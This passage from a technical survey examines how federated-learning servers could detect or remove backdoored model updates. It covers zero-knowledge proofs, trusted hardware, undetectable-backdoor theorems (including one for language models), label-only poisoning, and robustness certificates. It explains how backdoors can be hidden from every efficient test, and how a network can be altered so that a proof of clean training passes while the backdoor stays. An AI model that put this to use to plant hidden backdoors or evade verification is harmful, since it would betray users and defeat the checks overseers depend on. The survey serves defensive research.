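The estimate may be optimistic because it assumes that a small model is as efficient to prove, per parameter, as the large ones in the table. Xia and colleagues list times of 41 to 59 seconds for auditing a model of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on one 512-token input with Liang and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* protocol. A thousand such audits would take 11 to 16 hours, two to three times as long as they would at zkLLM's rate.

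The estimate also leaves out the time to commit to the weights. A company serving one model does this once, but a federated client must commit to new weights in every round. This adds little time, because FlashProve took 2,324 seconds to commit to 400.7 billion parameters, and at that rate 1.3 billion would take about 8 seconds.

A trigger search needs far more runs. Suppose the client searches for a trigger for each of 10 target outputs, using 1,000 steps per target and 100 prompts per step, for a total of a million prompts. Counting each gradient as three forward passes, as before, the client has to prove the equivalent of 3 million forward passes, or about 1.5 billion tokens. This takes about 13 days at 0.56 picoseconds and almost two years at zkLLM's rate.

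The estimate of three passes is somewhat high. The search never changes the weights, so it needs no gradients for them, and two passes may be closer, which would reduce the 13 days to about nine. But the fast provers were built for forward passes, and nobody has shown that they can prove gradients at the same rate. The fine-tuning prover mentioned earlier handles gradients, but at its measured speed on an A100, proving the search would take about four and a half months.

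All the fast rates were measured on single GPUs of a kind found in data centres and high-end workstations, in machines that also have a lot of ordinary memory. FlashProve needs about 260 GB. A hospital or bank might have such hardware, but phones and most small organisations do not. When Xia and colleagues ran one prover on 24 processor threads, proving a 270-million-parameter model on 512 tokens took 27 minutes and 146 GB of memory. At that rate, proving the 1,000 prompts for a model with 1.3 billion parameters would take about three months.

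A client could rent a GPU to make the proof, but the rented machine would have to hold the weights and any private test data. The client would then have to trust the cloud company with the same information it is hiding from the server.

Uploading the proofs is another burden. FlashProve's proofs are about 18.8 MB per request, so 1,000 separate proofs would total nearly 19 GB. Combining them into one proof would reduce the upload but takes additional work.

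FlashProve and Sable also do not fit secure aggregation directly, because they commit to weights with hashes. A client would have to add a Pedersen commitment and a proof that both commitments contain the same weights. zkLLM is slower, but it may be easier to connect to secure aggregation because its elliptic-curve commitments are similar to Pedersen's.

At today's best proving rates, a well-equipped client could prove a test that runs the model a few thousand times. Proving a full trigger search in every round looks impractical, even for a language model this small.

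### Running the test inside secure hardware

Trusted execution environments avoid nearly all of this work, since the processor runs the test normally and only adds a signed statement of which code ran. Judging by FlashProve's overhead, the 1,000 prompts would take about 5 seconds on a data-centre GPU without a proof, and the trigger search about four hours. The trusted hardware would add little to these times. It can also test the floating-point model itself, which avoids the rounding mismatch.

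CrowdGuard, a defence that Rieger, Krauß and colleagues published in 2024, uses trusted execution environments to detect poisoned models in federated learning. Clients receive one another's models inside these environments, which are supposed to stop them from reading the weights. Each client runs the models on its own data, looks for unusual behaviour in the hidden layers, and votes on which models seem poisoned. The server, also using secure hardware, groups the votes to limit the influence of dishonest clients. In the published experiments, CrowdGuard identified all the poisoned models without rejecting clean ones in various scenarios, including some where clients had different kinds of data.

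The design also allows some better tests. The tests use private data from many clients, so an attacker cannot practice on the exact examples beforehand. They can also compare models with one another.

In return, everyone has to trust the hardware. According to Song, this means trusting the chip maker's root keys, the firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can sign reports for tests that never ran, and these will look the same as real ones. CrowdGuard also needs enough honest voters.

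A breach of CrowdGuard's secure hardware would do more damage than a flaw in a proof system. An unsound proof system may let a backdoored update through, but the honest clients' weights stay on their own machines. CrowdGuard sends those weights to other clients' machines, so a malicious client that breaks into its own chip could read them as well as falsify its votes.

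## Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Faster provers would let clients run more thorough tests, but some backdoors would pass those too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to every weight, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers only simple networks. Later work extends it to larger ones, usually with a weaker guarantee or an unusual condition. It is not obvious that any of these results applies to a federated update.

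### Black-box and white-box undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues compare two training programs: Train, which produces a clean classifier, and Backdoor, which an attacker uses to produce a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the classifier's output on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish Backdoor's classifiers from Train's.

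An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the size of the problem. Its advantage is the difference between the probability that it answers "clean" for a clean model and the probability that it does so for a backdoored one. Undetectability requires every efficient algorithm's advantage to be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n.

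No efficient algorithm that can only run the model on inputs of its choice can detect a black-box undetectable backdoor, so an accuracy test will miss it. A white-box undetectable backdoor stays hidden even from efficient algorithms that receive the full description of the model, so weight inspection and trigger reconstruction will miss it too.

### What this means for a backdoor test

Suppose an efficient test T passes 99% of clean models. Anyone can turn T into a detector by answering "clean" when a model passes. The detector's advantage is the difference between T's pass rates on clean and backdoored models. If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, this difference is at most some negligible γ, so

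Pr[T passes | backdoored] ≥ 0.99 − γ.

More generally, a test with false alarm rate α has a miss rate β of at least 1 − α − γ. A server could do just as well by rejecting one client in 100 at random. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a test that catches half of the backdoored models must also reject about half of the clean ones. Combining 20 tests doesn't help either, since the combination is itself an efficient test. The argument makes no assumption about how T works, so it also applies to future efficient tests.

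A zero-knowledge proof of T cannot improve on this, because it tells the server no more than running T on the weights would.

The argument applies only to tests of the weights, so an honest client that knows where its weights came from could get around it by proving their origin. The client's own account of its random choices is not enough for this. In one of the 2022 constructions, the attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and manipulates only the random numbers, and the backdoor stays undetectable even if the attacker reveals them. The server would have to supply the random numbers or otherwise ensure that they are genuine.

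Undetectable backdoors also limit robustness certificates. In a model with such a backdoor, every input has a nearby input that gets a different answer, so a sound method can never certify the model over a region that includes both. An efficient, sound method that certified clean models from their weights would therefore distinguish them from backdoored ones. This is impossible if the training algorithm allows a white-box undetectable backdoor, so any such method must also fail to certify nearly all clean models that the algorithm produces.

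### The 2022 results

The black-box result applies to any training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, and nearly all of cryptography needs the same assumption. The backdoor responds to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce.

Even someone with all the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Trigger reconstruction therefore cannot find the planted trigger. Weight inspection might still work, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the network that checks signatures.

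The strongest white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a method that trains only the output weights of a network with one hidden layer of cosine units. The weights into the hidden layer are random and stay fixed. If certain lattice problems are hard, an attacker can choose these fixed weights so that they look random but contain a backdoor. For inputs with d entries, the trigger changes only about d^ε of them, for any ε above zero that the attacker chooses. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, that is about ten entries, ignoring constant factors.

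This backdoor has two weaknesses that give its owner less exclusive power than the theorem might suggest. The attacker adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can recover the vector by subtraction and use the backdoor too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* also notes that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the attacker at finding adversarial inputs.

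Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary scientific software, showing that an attacker needs no specialised cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models. However, by default they used an approximation to the distribution in the theorem, and passing standard statistical tests is far easier than evading detection by every efficient algorithm.

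A second white-box result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. It assumes that Sparse PCA is hard, the problem of telling whether random vectors vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. The guarantee is weaker because, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out, a detector's advantage approaches zero as the network grows but need not be negligible.

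This could matter in federated learning, where the server may see many updates from the same client. Suppose a test fails 1% of clean models and 3% of backdoored ones. One failure is only weak evidence that a model is backdoored, but a client that submitted backdoored models in 1,000 rounds would fail about 30 times, instead of the 10 expected from clean models, which is unlikely to be chance. If the test had only a negligible advantage, the server could not expose the client in any realistic number of rounds.

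### Larger networks

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of deeper networks and to language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that if two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. The technique is far too slow for practical use. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, even the backdoor-free models in this result must contain scrambled circuits. Ordinary trained networks do not contain them, so the result does not show that someone could hide a backdoor in an ordinary network.

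*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* covers more ordinary image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker starts from a trained model, makes a small structured change to its last layers and hides it under random noise. If Sparse PCA is hard, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the backdoored model from the same trained model with only the noise added. As in the ReLU result, the algorithm's advantage over random guessing approaches zero but need not be negligible.

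The weak point is the comparison with a noisy model. Eggen and colleagues object that training does not naturally produce such models. The proof treats the noisy model as clean because the noise changes none of the original's answers, provided the original classifies its inputs confidently enough. But the backdoored models in the experiments were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. If the noisy models keep the original accuracy, a server that knows this accuracy could often tell a backdoored model from a noisy one with 10,000 test images, because random variation in a sample of that size is much smaller than the drop in accuracy. The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow, so it does not rule this out at the sizes tested.

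The attack still did well against existing detectors. It succeeded on at least 93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. A detector with that advantage might flag 17% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones.

Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction that a trained network already uses to separate two classes, instead of adding noise, and change only one layer. None of the five defences tested, including Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, could neutralise the backdoor without making the model unusable. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but have not proved it. They argue that every trained network contains directions that an attacker can exploit, so an attacker may only need to find one. This fits the earlier finding by Dao and colleagues that some triggers work before any malicious client has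 trained on them.

### A backdoor that makes different inputs look alike

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, proves without a hardness assumption that backdoors in certain deep networks can be undetectable. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers must neither shrink nor stretch distances too much.

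The attacker holds a secret vector z. Adding z to any input x barely changes the model's output, even though x and x + z are far apart. For example, a layer that computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ gives the same output after someone adds (2, 3) to the input, because 3 · 2 − 2 · 3 = 0. Anyone can find such a vector for a layer this small, but for a large random matrix, finding one that works nearly as well as the attacker's is as hard as the lattice problems behind much of modern cryptography. An attacker might use z to make an image-comparison system treat two different images as the same. Tests such as Neural Cleanse don't search for this kind of backdoor, because they look for small changes that produce a chosen label.

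The guarantee uses total variation distance, which is the largest advantage that any algorithm can have, even with unlimited computing time. The distance between clean and backdoored models is at most about

√(m/n),

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is 0.1, so a test that passes 99% of clean models must pass at least 89% of backdoored ones. This gap is not negligible, and it shrinks slowly. Reducing it to 0.01 with the same m would take a million inputs.

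The attacker's advantage over everyone else grows much faster. The paper measures it by dividing the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve by the largest difference that the secret vector leaves. This ratio is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · B),

where B measures how much the later layers distort distances. For the same n and m, it is about 10²⁷ divided by B, again ignoring smaller factors. This part does rely on a hardness assumption. If the assumption failed, outsiders might be able to find such vectors too, but the clean and backdoored models would be no easier to tell apart.

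### Do the hardness assumptions still stand?

The assumptions are worth re-examining after new results on lattice problems in late 2026. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical hard problem is to find a short vector between two of its points. Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November, and two weeks later the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) gave its view in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

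The main result is a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. It runs in about n^(log n) time in the simplest cases, far less than cryptographers had expected for large n. The backdoor for random Fourier features relies on unstructured lattices. Anthropic reported no improved classical or quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and some of its findings strengthen the theory behind those systems. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that they are secure.

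The assumption also has broader support than it did in 2022. The original proof relied on lattice problems being hard for quantum computers, but Collins and colleagues cite a later proof that needs lattice problems to be hard only for classical computers.

There is less reason to be confident that Sparse PCA is hard, which both the ReLU result and the result for pre-trained image classifiers depend on. Its hardness follows from a conjecture about finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. CIRG's assessment doesn't discuss either problem, but it mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how slowly certain logic problems must be solved. It therefore seems unwise to treat a conjecture as secure just because it is old.

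If one of these assumptions were false, the proof of undetectability that relies on it would no longer hold. The server would still need a detector fast enough to use, and a client could prove the detector's result only if the detector fit into a circuit.

### From outsourced training to federated learning

Most of these results describe a customer who buys a finished model from an untrusted company. The company controls the random starting weights and sometimes the architecture. In federated learning, the server sets both, and a client controls only the weights it submits.

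| Backdoor | What the attacker must control | Does a federated client control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | enough of the network to check a signature | perhaps, if the network has spare units |
| Random Fourier features or random ReLU layer | the random first layer | no, if the server fixes that layer |
| Obfuscated circuits | a network that contains such circuits | only if the shared model already contains them |
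| Noise on a pre-trained classifier | the last layers, including the added noise | yes, but honest clients do not normally add this noise |
| Frozen compressing layer | the random first layer | no, if the server fixes that layer |

If the first layer is fixed, the server can easily catch a client that replaces it, because it can require proof that the layer has not changed. If clients can train the first layer, an honest update usually moves it only slightly from the shared weights, so a new random layer would stand out however random it looked.

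The pre-trained case comes closest, since the shared model can serve as the trained model in the theorem. But the theorem compares the backdoored weights with the shared weights plus noise, whereas an honest client submits the shared weights plus the result of gradient descent. A test that rejected every update resembling pure noise would stop the attack without contradicting the theorem. The attack might work better in a system that uses differential privacy, where honest clients add random noise to their updates to hide individual records, because those updates would look more like the theorem's clean models. Averaging would still weaken the backdoor, and scaling up the malicious update to compensate would also scale up the noise that hides the backdoor.

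A signature backdoor is possible in principle, because the client can submit any weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into four layers. An update containing such a backdoor would pass every accuracy test, and finding the planted trigger would be infeasible. However, the backdoor might need large changes to the weights, which norm limits would block. Averaging the update with others would also disturb the signature check, which depends on exact calculations.

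None of these theorems therefore shows that a malicious client can produce a white-box undetectable update in an ordinary federated system, or that a good test for backdoors exists. The server doesn't know what data an honest client has, so its test must accept clean updates trained on many kinds of data, and an attacker can try to imitate any of these updates.

The server is much better placed to use these attacks because it chooses the starting weights. If the shared model keeps a random first layer fixed, a malicious server could plant a backdoor there before the first round, and the clients would have no efficient way to detect it. To prevent this, the clients and the server could generate the layer from jointly chosen random numbers.

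### Backdoors that enter only through labels

Suppose clients can influence the model only through their data, for example because each must prove that it trained as prescribed. Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that many attackers then lose an important advantage.

Kaneko considers a rule V that outputs 1 if an input contains a trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker labels a set of inputs using V and trains a model on them. Nothing else in the training, including the starting weights and random choices, may depend on V. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor.

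The proof is short. If the training works, the model recognises triggers, so the training procedure can learn V from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get such a model too.

Suppose the attacker trains on 500 texts, half of them with the trigger, and the resulting model responds to 98% of triggered texts and 1% of others. A defender with 500 such texts can expect to train a recogniser of about the same quality, which would be wrong on about 1.5% of texts if half contain the trigger. If V were too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker's own training would fail too. So if this method installs a rule that the attacker's model applies reliably, a defender with enough examples can reconstruct that rule.

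Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When recognising the trigger required solving a problem related to the lattice problems above, both stayed at chance. Backdoors from earlier research that respond to sentence structure, writing style or word statistics showed the same pattern.

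This does not conflict with the undetectability results, in which the attacker controls the random numbers or the weights directly. It also doesn't provide a backdoor test, because the defender needs inputs already labelled as triggers, and a server that has them already knows that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behaviour.

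The theorem is more useful after an attack, when a server that has collected enough triggered inputs can train a filter to recognise new ones. However, the theorem may not cover an attacker who optimises the training inputs as well as their labels. A federated client could do this and still give a valid proof of training.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

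Their simplest method works when the correct answers lie close to a linear function. Suppose the correct answer is always 2x + 1 and the model is right almost everywhere, but an attacker has changed its answer at x = 3 to 100. A user who wants the answer at 3 can instead query the model at two random points, such as 5 and 8. The model returns 11 and 17, and the line through these answers gives 7 at x = 3, which is correct. The user repeats this with other random points and takes the median result, in case the model is also wrong at a few of them. When choosing where to corrupt the model, the attacker can't predict which points the user will query.

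When a problem has many input variables, small errors grow as the user extends the line. To get an answer within 1 of the correct value with n = 1,000 variables, the basic theorem requires the model to be within 1/20,000 on most inputs. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, an improved version reduces the growth in error from about n to n^0.9, or from 1,000 to about 500 here. For polynomials of degree k, the errors can grow by a factor of about (nk²)^k, which is roughly 7 × 10¹¹ for 1,000 variables and degree 3, before constant factors.

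Another method produces a new model. It works for certain functions of strings of +1s and −1s, including shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few entries. The method uses the suspect model to find which patterns in the input matter, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data. The new model is statistically almost identical to one drawn from a clean distribution that the defender chose, whatever the attacker did to the suspect model.

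Both methods require the suspect model to be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a sample. They also require the correct answers to have the assumed mathematical form, which the defender usually has to accept without checking. Nobody knows such a form for recognising photographs or continuing text, so the theorems don't yet cover the models that most federated systems train.

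Randomised smoothing is a less demanding defence that averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of an input, so nearby inputs get similar answers. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this blocks triggers that are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that the attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that averaging returns the corrupted answer.

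### Proving that a removal step took place

A client could prove in zero knowledge that it applied a removal method. It would commit to its trained weights w, receive a random number r from the server, and compute

w′ = Remove(w, r).

The client would then submit w′ with a proof that the calculation was correct. The witness is w and the steps of the calculation, which an honest client has. If Remove came with a theorem like the ones above, this proof would give a stronger guarantee than any proof that a model passed a test, because it would have no miss rate and cover even undetectable backdoors.

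The client would also have to prove that w was accurate enough. Any labelled data the method uses would have to come from someone else, since a malicious client could supply false labels. A more basic obstacle is that the method that produces a whole new model returns a list of input patterns with a weight for each, which the server cannot average with a neural network's weights.

Ordinary removal methods do return network weights, but without a comparable guarantee. Suppose the server asks each client to prove that it ended its training with 100 steps of gradient descent on clean data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and has a gradient of zero for every loss function. Gradient descent therefore leaves the converted network's weights unchanged. If the server's architecture has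 room for the extra layer, a client can convert its backdoored network and truthfully prove that it completed all 100 steps, with the backdoor still in place.

As with pruning, the server can often apply a removal method to the shared model without any proof from the clients. The method for linear functions needs only the model's outputs, so anyone using the finished model can apply it one input at a time.

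## Proving that no small change to an input alters the output

Tests on sample inputs miss triggers that the samples don't contain, and adding random noise to the samples barely helps. Suppose a backdoor in an image classifier activates when 50 particular pixels are all slightly brighter than usual. Faint random noise brightens each pixel with probability 1/2, so it activates the backdoor with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. A robustness certificate proves that no change to an input up to a stated size alters the output, and this includes the attacker's trigger if it is within that size.

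*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* uses verifiable random numbers to sample inputs, then proves how the model behaves on them. This avoids the heavy computation of exact verification, but it tests only the sampled inputs, so it would almost certainly miss the 50-pixel backdoor.

### Local robustness

The claim in a robustness certificate, that every input near x₀ gets the same label as x₀, is called local robustness. Methods for proving it work with the scores that the model gives to the labels. If c is the label with the highest score at x₀, the model is locally robust at x₀ for distance ε if

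f_c(x) − f_t(x) > 0

for every other label t and every input x whose entries each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. The difference between the two scores is the margin. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.01 at the same time.

Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is locally robust is NP-hard, so practical methods compute a lower bound on the margin instead. A positive bound proves that no allowed change to the input alters the output, but a negative bound is inconclusive.

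### Bounding two neurons by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), margin = h₁ − h₂ + 1.

At the input (2, 1), the units output 3 and 1, and the margin is 3. With ε = 1, x₁ can be anything from 1 to 3 and x₂ anything from 0 to 2.

The simplest method tracks the range of each unit separately. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 5, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 3. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which is too low to prove that the output stays the same. This bound is too pessimistic because the calculation uses x₁ = 1 in the first unit and x₁ = 3 in the second, which cannot both be true.

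Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x₁ and x₂ in the formula. The first unit's input is always positive, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. For the second unit, draw a straight line through ReLU's values at the two ends of its range, which are 0 at −1 and 3 at 3. ReLU never rises above this line between the ends, so h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1). Substituting gives

margin ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 1 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.25.

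The right side is smallest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals 0.5, so no input in the region can change the label.

For this network, the claim is true for distances up to 1.5, but separate ranges prove it only below 0.75 and linear bounds only below about 1.17. Splitting the region can close some of the gap. At ε = 1.2, the linear limit is −0.1, but halving the range of x₂ and bounding each half separately gives limits of about 0.47 and 2.07, which together prove the claim. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that one calculation of linear bounds takes about as long as computing a gradient, so a computer can handle many pieces in parallel. A client that wants to keep its weights secret would also have to prove the result for every piece.

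### Deeper networks

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), extends this method to deep networks. It expresses the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, replaces each output with a line, and substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain. For a lower limit on the margin, outputs with positive weights need a line below the activation function and those with negative weights need one above it, which is why the example used an upper line for h₂.

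CROWN chooses the lines using the range of every unit, which it finds by running the same procedure on each layer in turn. For m layers of n units, the running time grows in proportion to m²n³. Zhang and colleagues obtained useful limits for networks with over 10,000 units.

### Proving the bounds without showing the weights

PANDA, a system by Zhong and colleagues, proves this calculation in zero knowledge. The client runs CROWN locally using rounded numbers, then commits to the weights and all the intermediate bounds. It uses sumchecks to prove the matrix arithmetic, and lookups to prove the rounding and the separation of positive from negative weights. It must also prove that each line stays on the correct side of the activation function across a whole interval.

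For ReLU, the upper line only has to match the function at both ends of the interval. The lower line must pass through zero with a slope of 0 or 1.

Functions such as tanh bend one way below zero and the other way above it, so a line that matches the curve at the ends of the interval may not bound the curve. CROWN searches for a suitable line step by step, which would be slow inside a circuit. PANDA runs the search outside the proof and checks only the resulting line. The gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where their slopes are equal. An S-shaped curve matches the line's slope at most twice, once on each side of zero, so PANDA needs to check at most four points.

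For example, suppose the client claims that the line 0.76z lies on or above tanh for all z from −1 to 0.

| Point | tanh | Line |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (left end) | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| −0.53 (same slope) | −0.49 | −0.41 |
| 0 (right end) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.53 (same slope) | 0.49 | 0.41 |

At 0.53 the line is below the curve, but this is harmless because 0.53 is outside the interval. The client can't simply tell the server so, since the interval depends on the secret weights. PANDA therefore requires

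(u − z)(line − curve) ≥ 0,

where u is the right end of the interval and z is the right-hand point with the same slope. Here the product is (0 − 0.53)(0.41 − 0.49), or about 0.04. If z were inside the interval, the first factor would be positive, and the line would have to be on or above the curve. The same inequality works in both cases, so the server doesn't learn which one applies. The lower line needs four similar inequalities.

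### Speed

Zhong and colleagues compared PANDA with FairProof, a 2024 system that can also prove local robustness. Each PANDA proof in this table covers one input and ran on a single processor core.

| System | Network | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | 2.9 million parameters, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| PANDA | 2.9 million parameters, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |
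| PANDA | 10 hidden neurons | 35 s | 1.2 s | 4 MB |
| FairProof | 10 hidden neurons | 66 s | 0.02 s | 0.02 MB |

FairProof goes through the possible combinations of active neurons, which can grow exponentially in number. On a digit classifier with only 20 hidden neurons, four of its five runs exceeded an hour and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 GiB. PANDA took 23 seconds on the same network.

Certifying many images in every round would still be slow. For 1,000 images and the larger ReLU network, a client would need about 63 hours on one core and to upload 17 GB. The server would need 2.7 hours to check each client's proofs.

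The published code also does not yet hide the weights, because it uses simpler versions of the underlying proofs. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the zero-knowledge versions would increase proving time by only a small constant factor.

A harder problem is that rounding could make a certificate false. In the two-neuron example, rounding the slope from 0.75 down to 0.7 would put the upper line at 2.8 where h₂ can reach 3. PANDA proves that the rounded calculation meets its constraints, but Zhong and colleagues have not proved that the rounded bounds are always valid. PANDA certified every claim in their experiments, but CROWN had already certified all of those claims, so the experiments did not test whether PANDA would accept false ones.

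Azkaban, a 2026 system by Das, Ng and colleagues, addresses this by tracking the possible rounding error, so that rounding provably cannot produce a false certificate. According to Zhong and colleagues, it uses a different bounding method, takes longer to generate proofs and produces much larger ones.

### Keeping the test input secret too

PANDA reveals x₀ and ε to both sides. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, which hides x₀ and ε from the model's owner. The two sides split their numbers into random shares and run CROWN jointly, so neither sees the other's data.

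In such a computation, it is slow to treat active and inactive neurons differently, because neither side may learn which is which. SecureCROWN uses one formula for the slope of every ReLU line:

slope = max(0, u) / (max(0, u) + max(0, −l)),

where l and u are the ends of the unit's range. For the range from −1 to 3, this gives 3/4, as in the example. For the range from 1 to 5 it gives 1, and for a range entirely below zero it gives 0. (The actual protocol adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

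SecureCROWN gave the same verdict as ordinary CROWN on every image tested, across eight networks. It took 0.1 to 200 seconds per image. The largest network required 604 MB of communication, plus 31 GB of random data that a trusted dealer prepared in advance.

With SecureCROWN, a server could keep its test images secret, so a client could not make its model robust around those images alone. However, the protocol assumes both sides follow the rules, so the client would still have to prove that it entered its committed weights. The server also learns the limit on the margin, which reveals more than a pass-or-fail result would.

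### A white patch is outside the region

Suppose the trigger is a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the black corner of an image of a handwritten digit. It changes nine pixels from 0 to 1, so a certificate covers it only if ε is at least 1. But a region with ε = 1 contains every image. Even ε = 0.5 is too large, because a uniformly grey image with brightness 0.5 is within that distance of every image. A model that was robust around both a 3 and a 7 would have to label the grey image as both.

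The distances that CROWN can certify are far smaller. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the average certified distance ranged from 0.013 to 0.045 for digit classifiers. A pattern that changes all 784 pixels by 0.013 changes the image by a total of about 10, compared with 9 for the white patch. A certificate at that distance rules out the faint pattern but not the patch. For networks trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the average was only 0.001 to 0.002. This is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, so the certified region around an image contains no other ordinary digital image.

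A rare phrase added to a text is usually outside the region too, because it changes the input far more than a typo or a synonym would. A certificate for one photograph also doesn't apply to another. The server can partly solve this by drawing random images after the client has committed to its weights. If the client certifies all 300 of 300 images, the server can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such images have a trigger within distance ε.

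### Regions made for patches

A certificate could instead allow the nine pixels of a 3 by 3 patch to take any value and keep the rest of the image fixed. CROWN's method works here too, since each pixel can have its own range. The patch has 676 possible positions in a digit image, so covering them all at PANDA's speed would take about 42 hours per image for the larger ReLU network.

Many clean models would fail a test that no small change to an input alters the output. Pham and Sun point out that changing a few pixels is often enough to fool a model on a single image. A backdoor is more unusual because the same patch works on most images. They therefore use linear bounds to work out the conditions a patch must meet to fool the model on each image. If the conditions for several images contradict each other, no single patch can fool the model on all of them.

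For example, suppose a patch has two pixels with brightness p₁ and p₂. It can fool the model on one image only if p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1.5, and on another only if p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.8. No patch can fool the model on both images, though each may be vulnerable to some patch. This would be easy to prove in zero knowledge, because subtracting the second condition from the first gives 0 ≥ 0.7. Any contradictory set of linear conditions has a weighted sum that is false whatever the pixel values, and the weights would be a short witness. PANDA does not do this, but its methods for proving linear bounds seem well suited to it.

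Another method, PatchCleanser, covers different parts of an image with a mask and checks whether the model's answers agree. It can certify an answer if the mask is large enough to hide the trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tried it on four kinds of trigger found in models that nobody had attacked, and PatchCleanser certified close to 0% of the cases. Many of these triggers spread over too much of the image for a mask to hide.

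### Averaging can break a certificate

In federated learning, a certificate for a client's model does not carry over to the shared model. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and the margin

3 − b · max(0, ax).

One client submits the weights a = 4 and b = 0.5, and another submits a = 0.5 and b = 4. Both models have the margin 3 − 2x for positive x, so both are robust at x = 1 to any change smaller than 0.5. Averaging the weights gives a = b = 2.25. The margin at x = 1 is then 3 − 5.06 = −2.06, so the shared model gives the wrong answer even at x = 1.

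As with other tests, the server can run CROWN on the shared model without a zero-knowledge proof. The calculation takes under half a second per image for a network of the size PANDA handled.

### The price in rejected clean models

Clean models often fail to get certificates. At ε = 0.015, Song and colleagues certified 49 of 100 images for a three-layer digit classifier and 30 of 99 for a seven-layer one. At ε = 0.1, they certified none for either model. In Zhong and colleagues' benchmarks, CROWN certified 54 of 100 claims about a medical-query classifier and 3 of 100 about a model that detects text written by robots. Some of the uncertified claims may have been false, but CROWN does not distinguish false claims from true ones it fails to prove.

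A server that required certificates for all 100 images would therefore reject many honest clients. If it required only 40, a backdoor that worked on the other 60 could pass the check.

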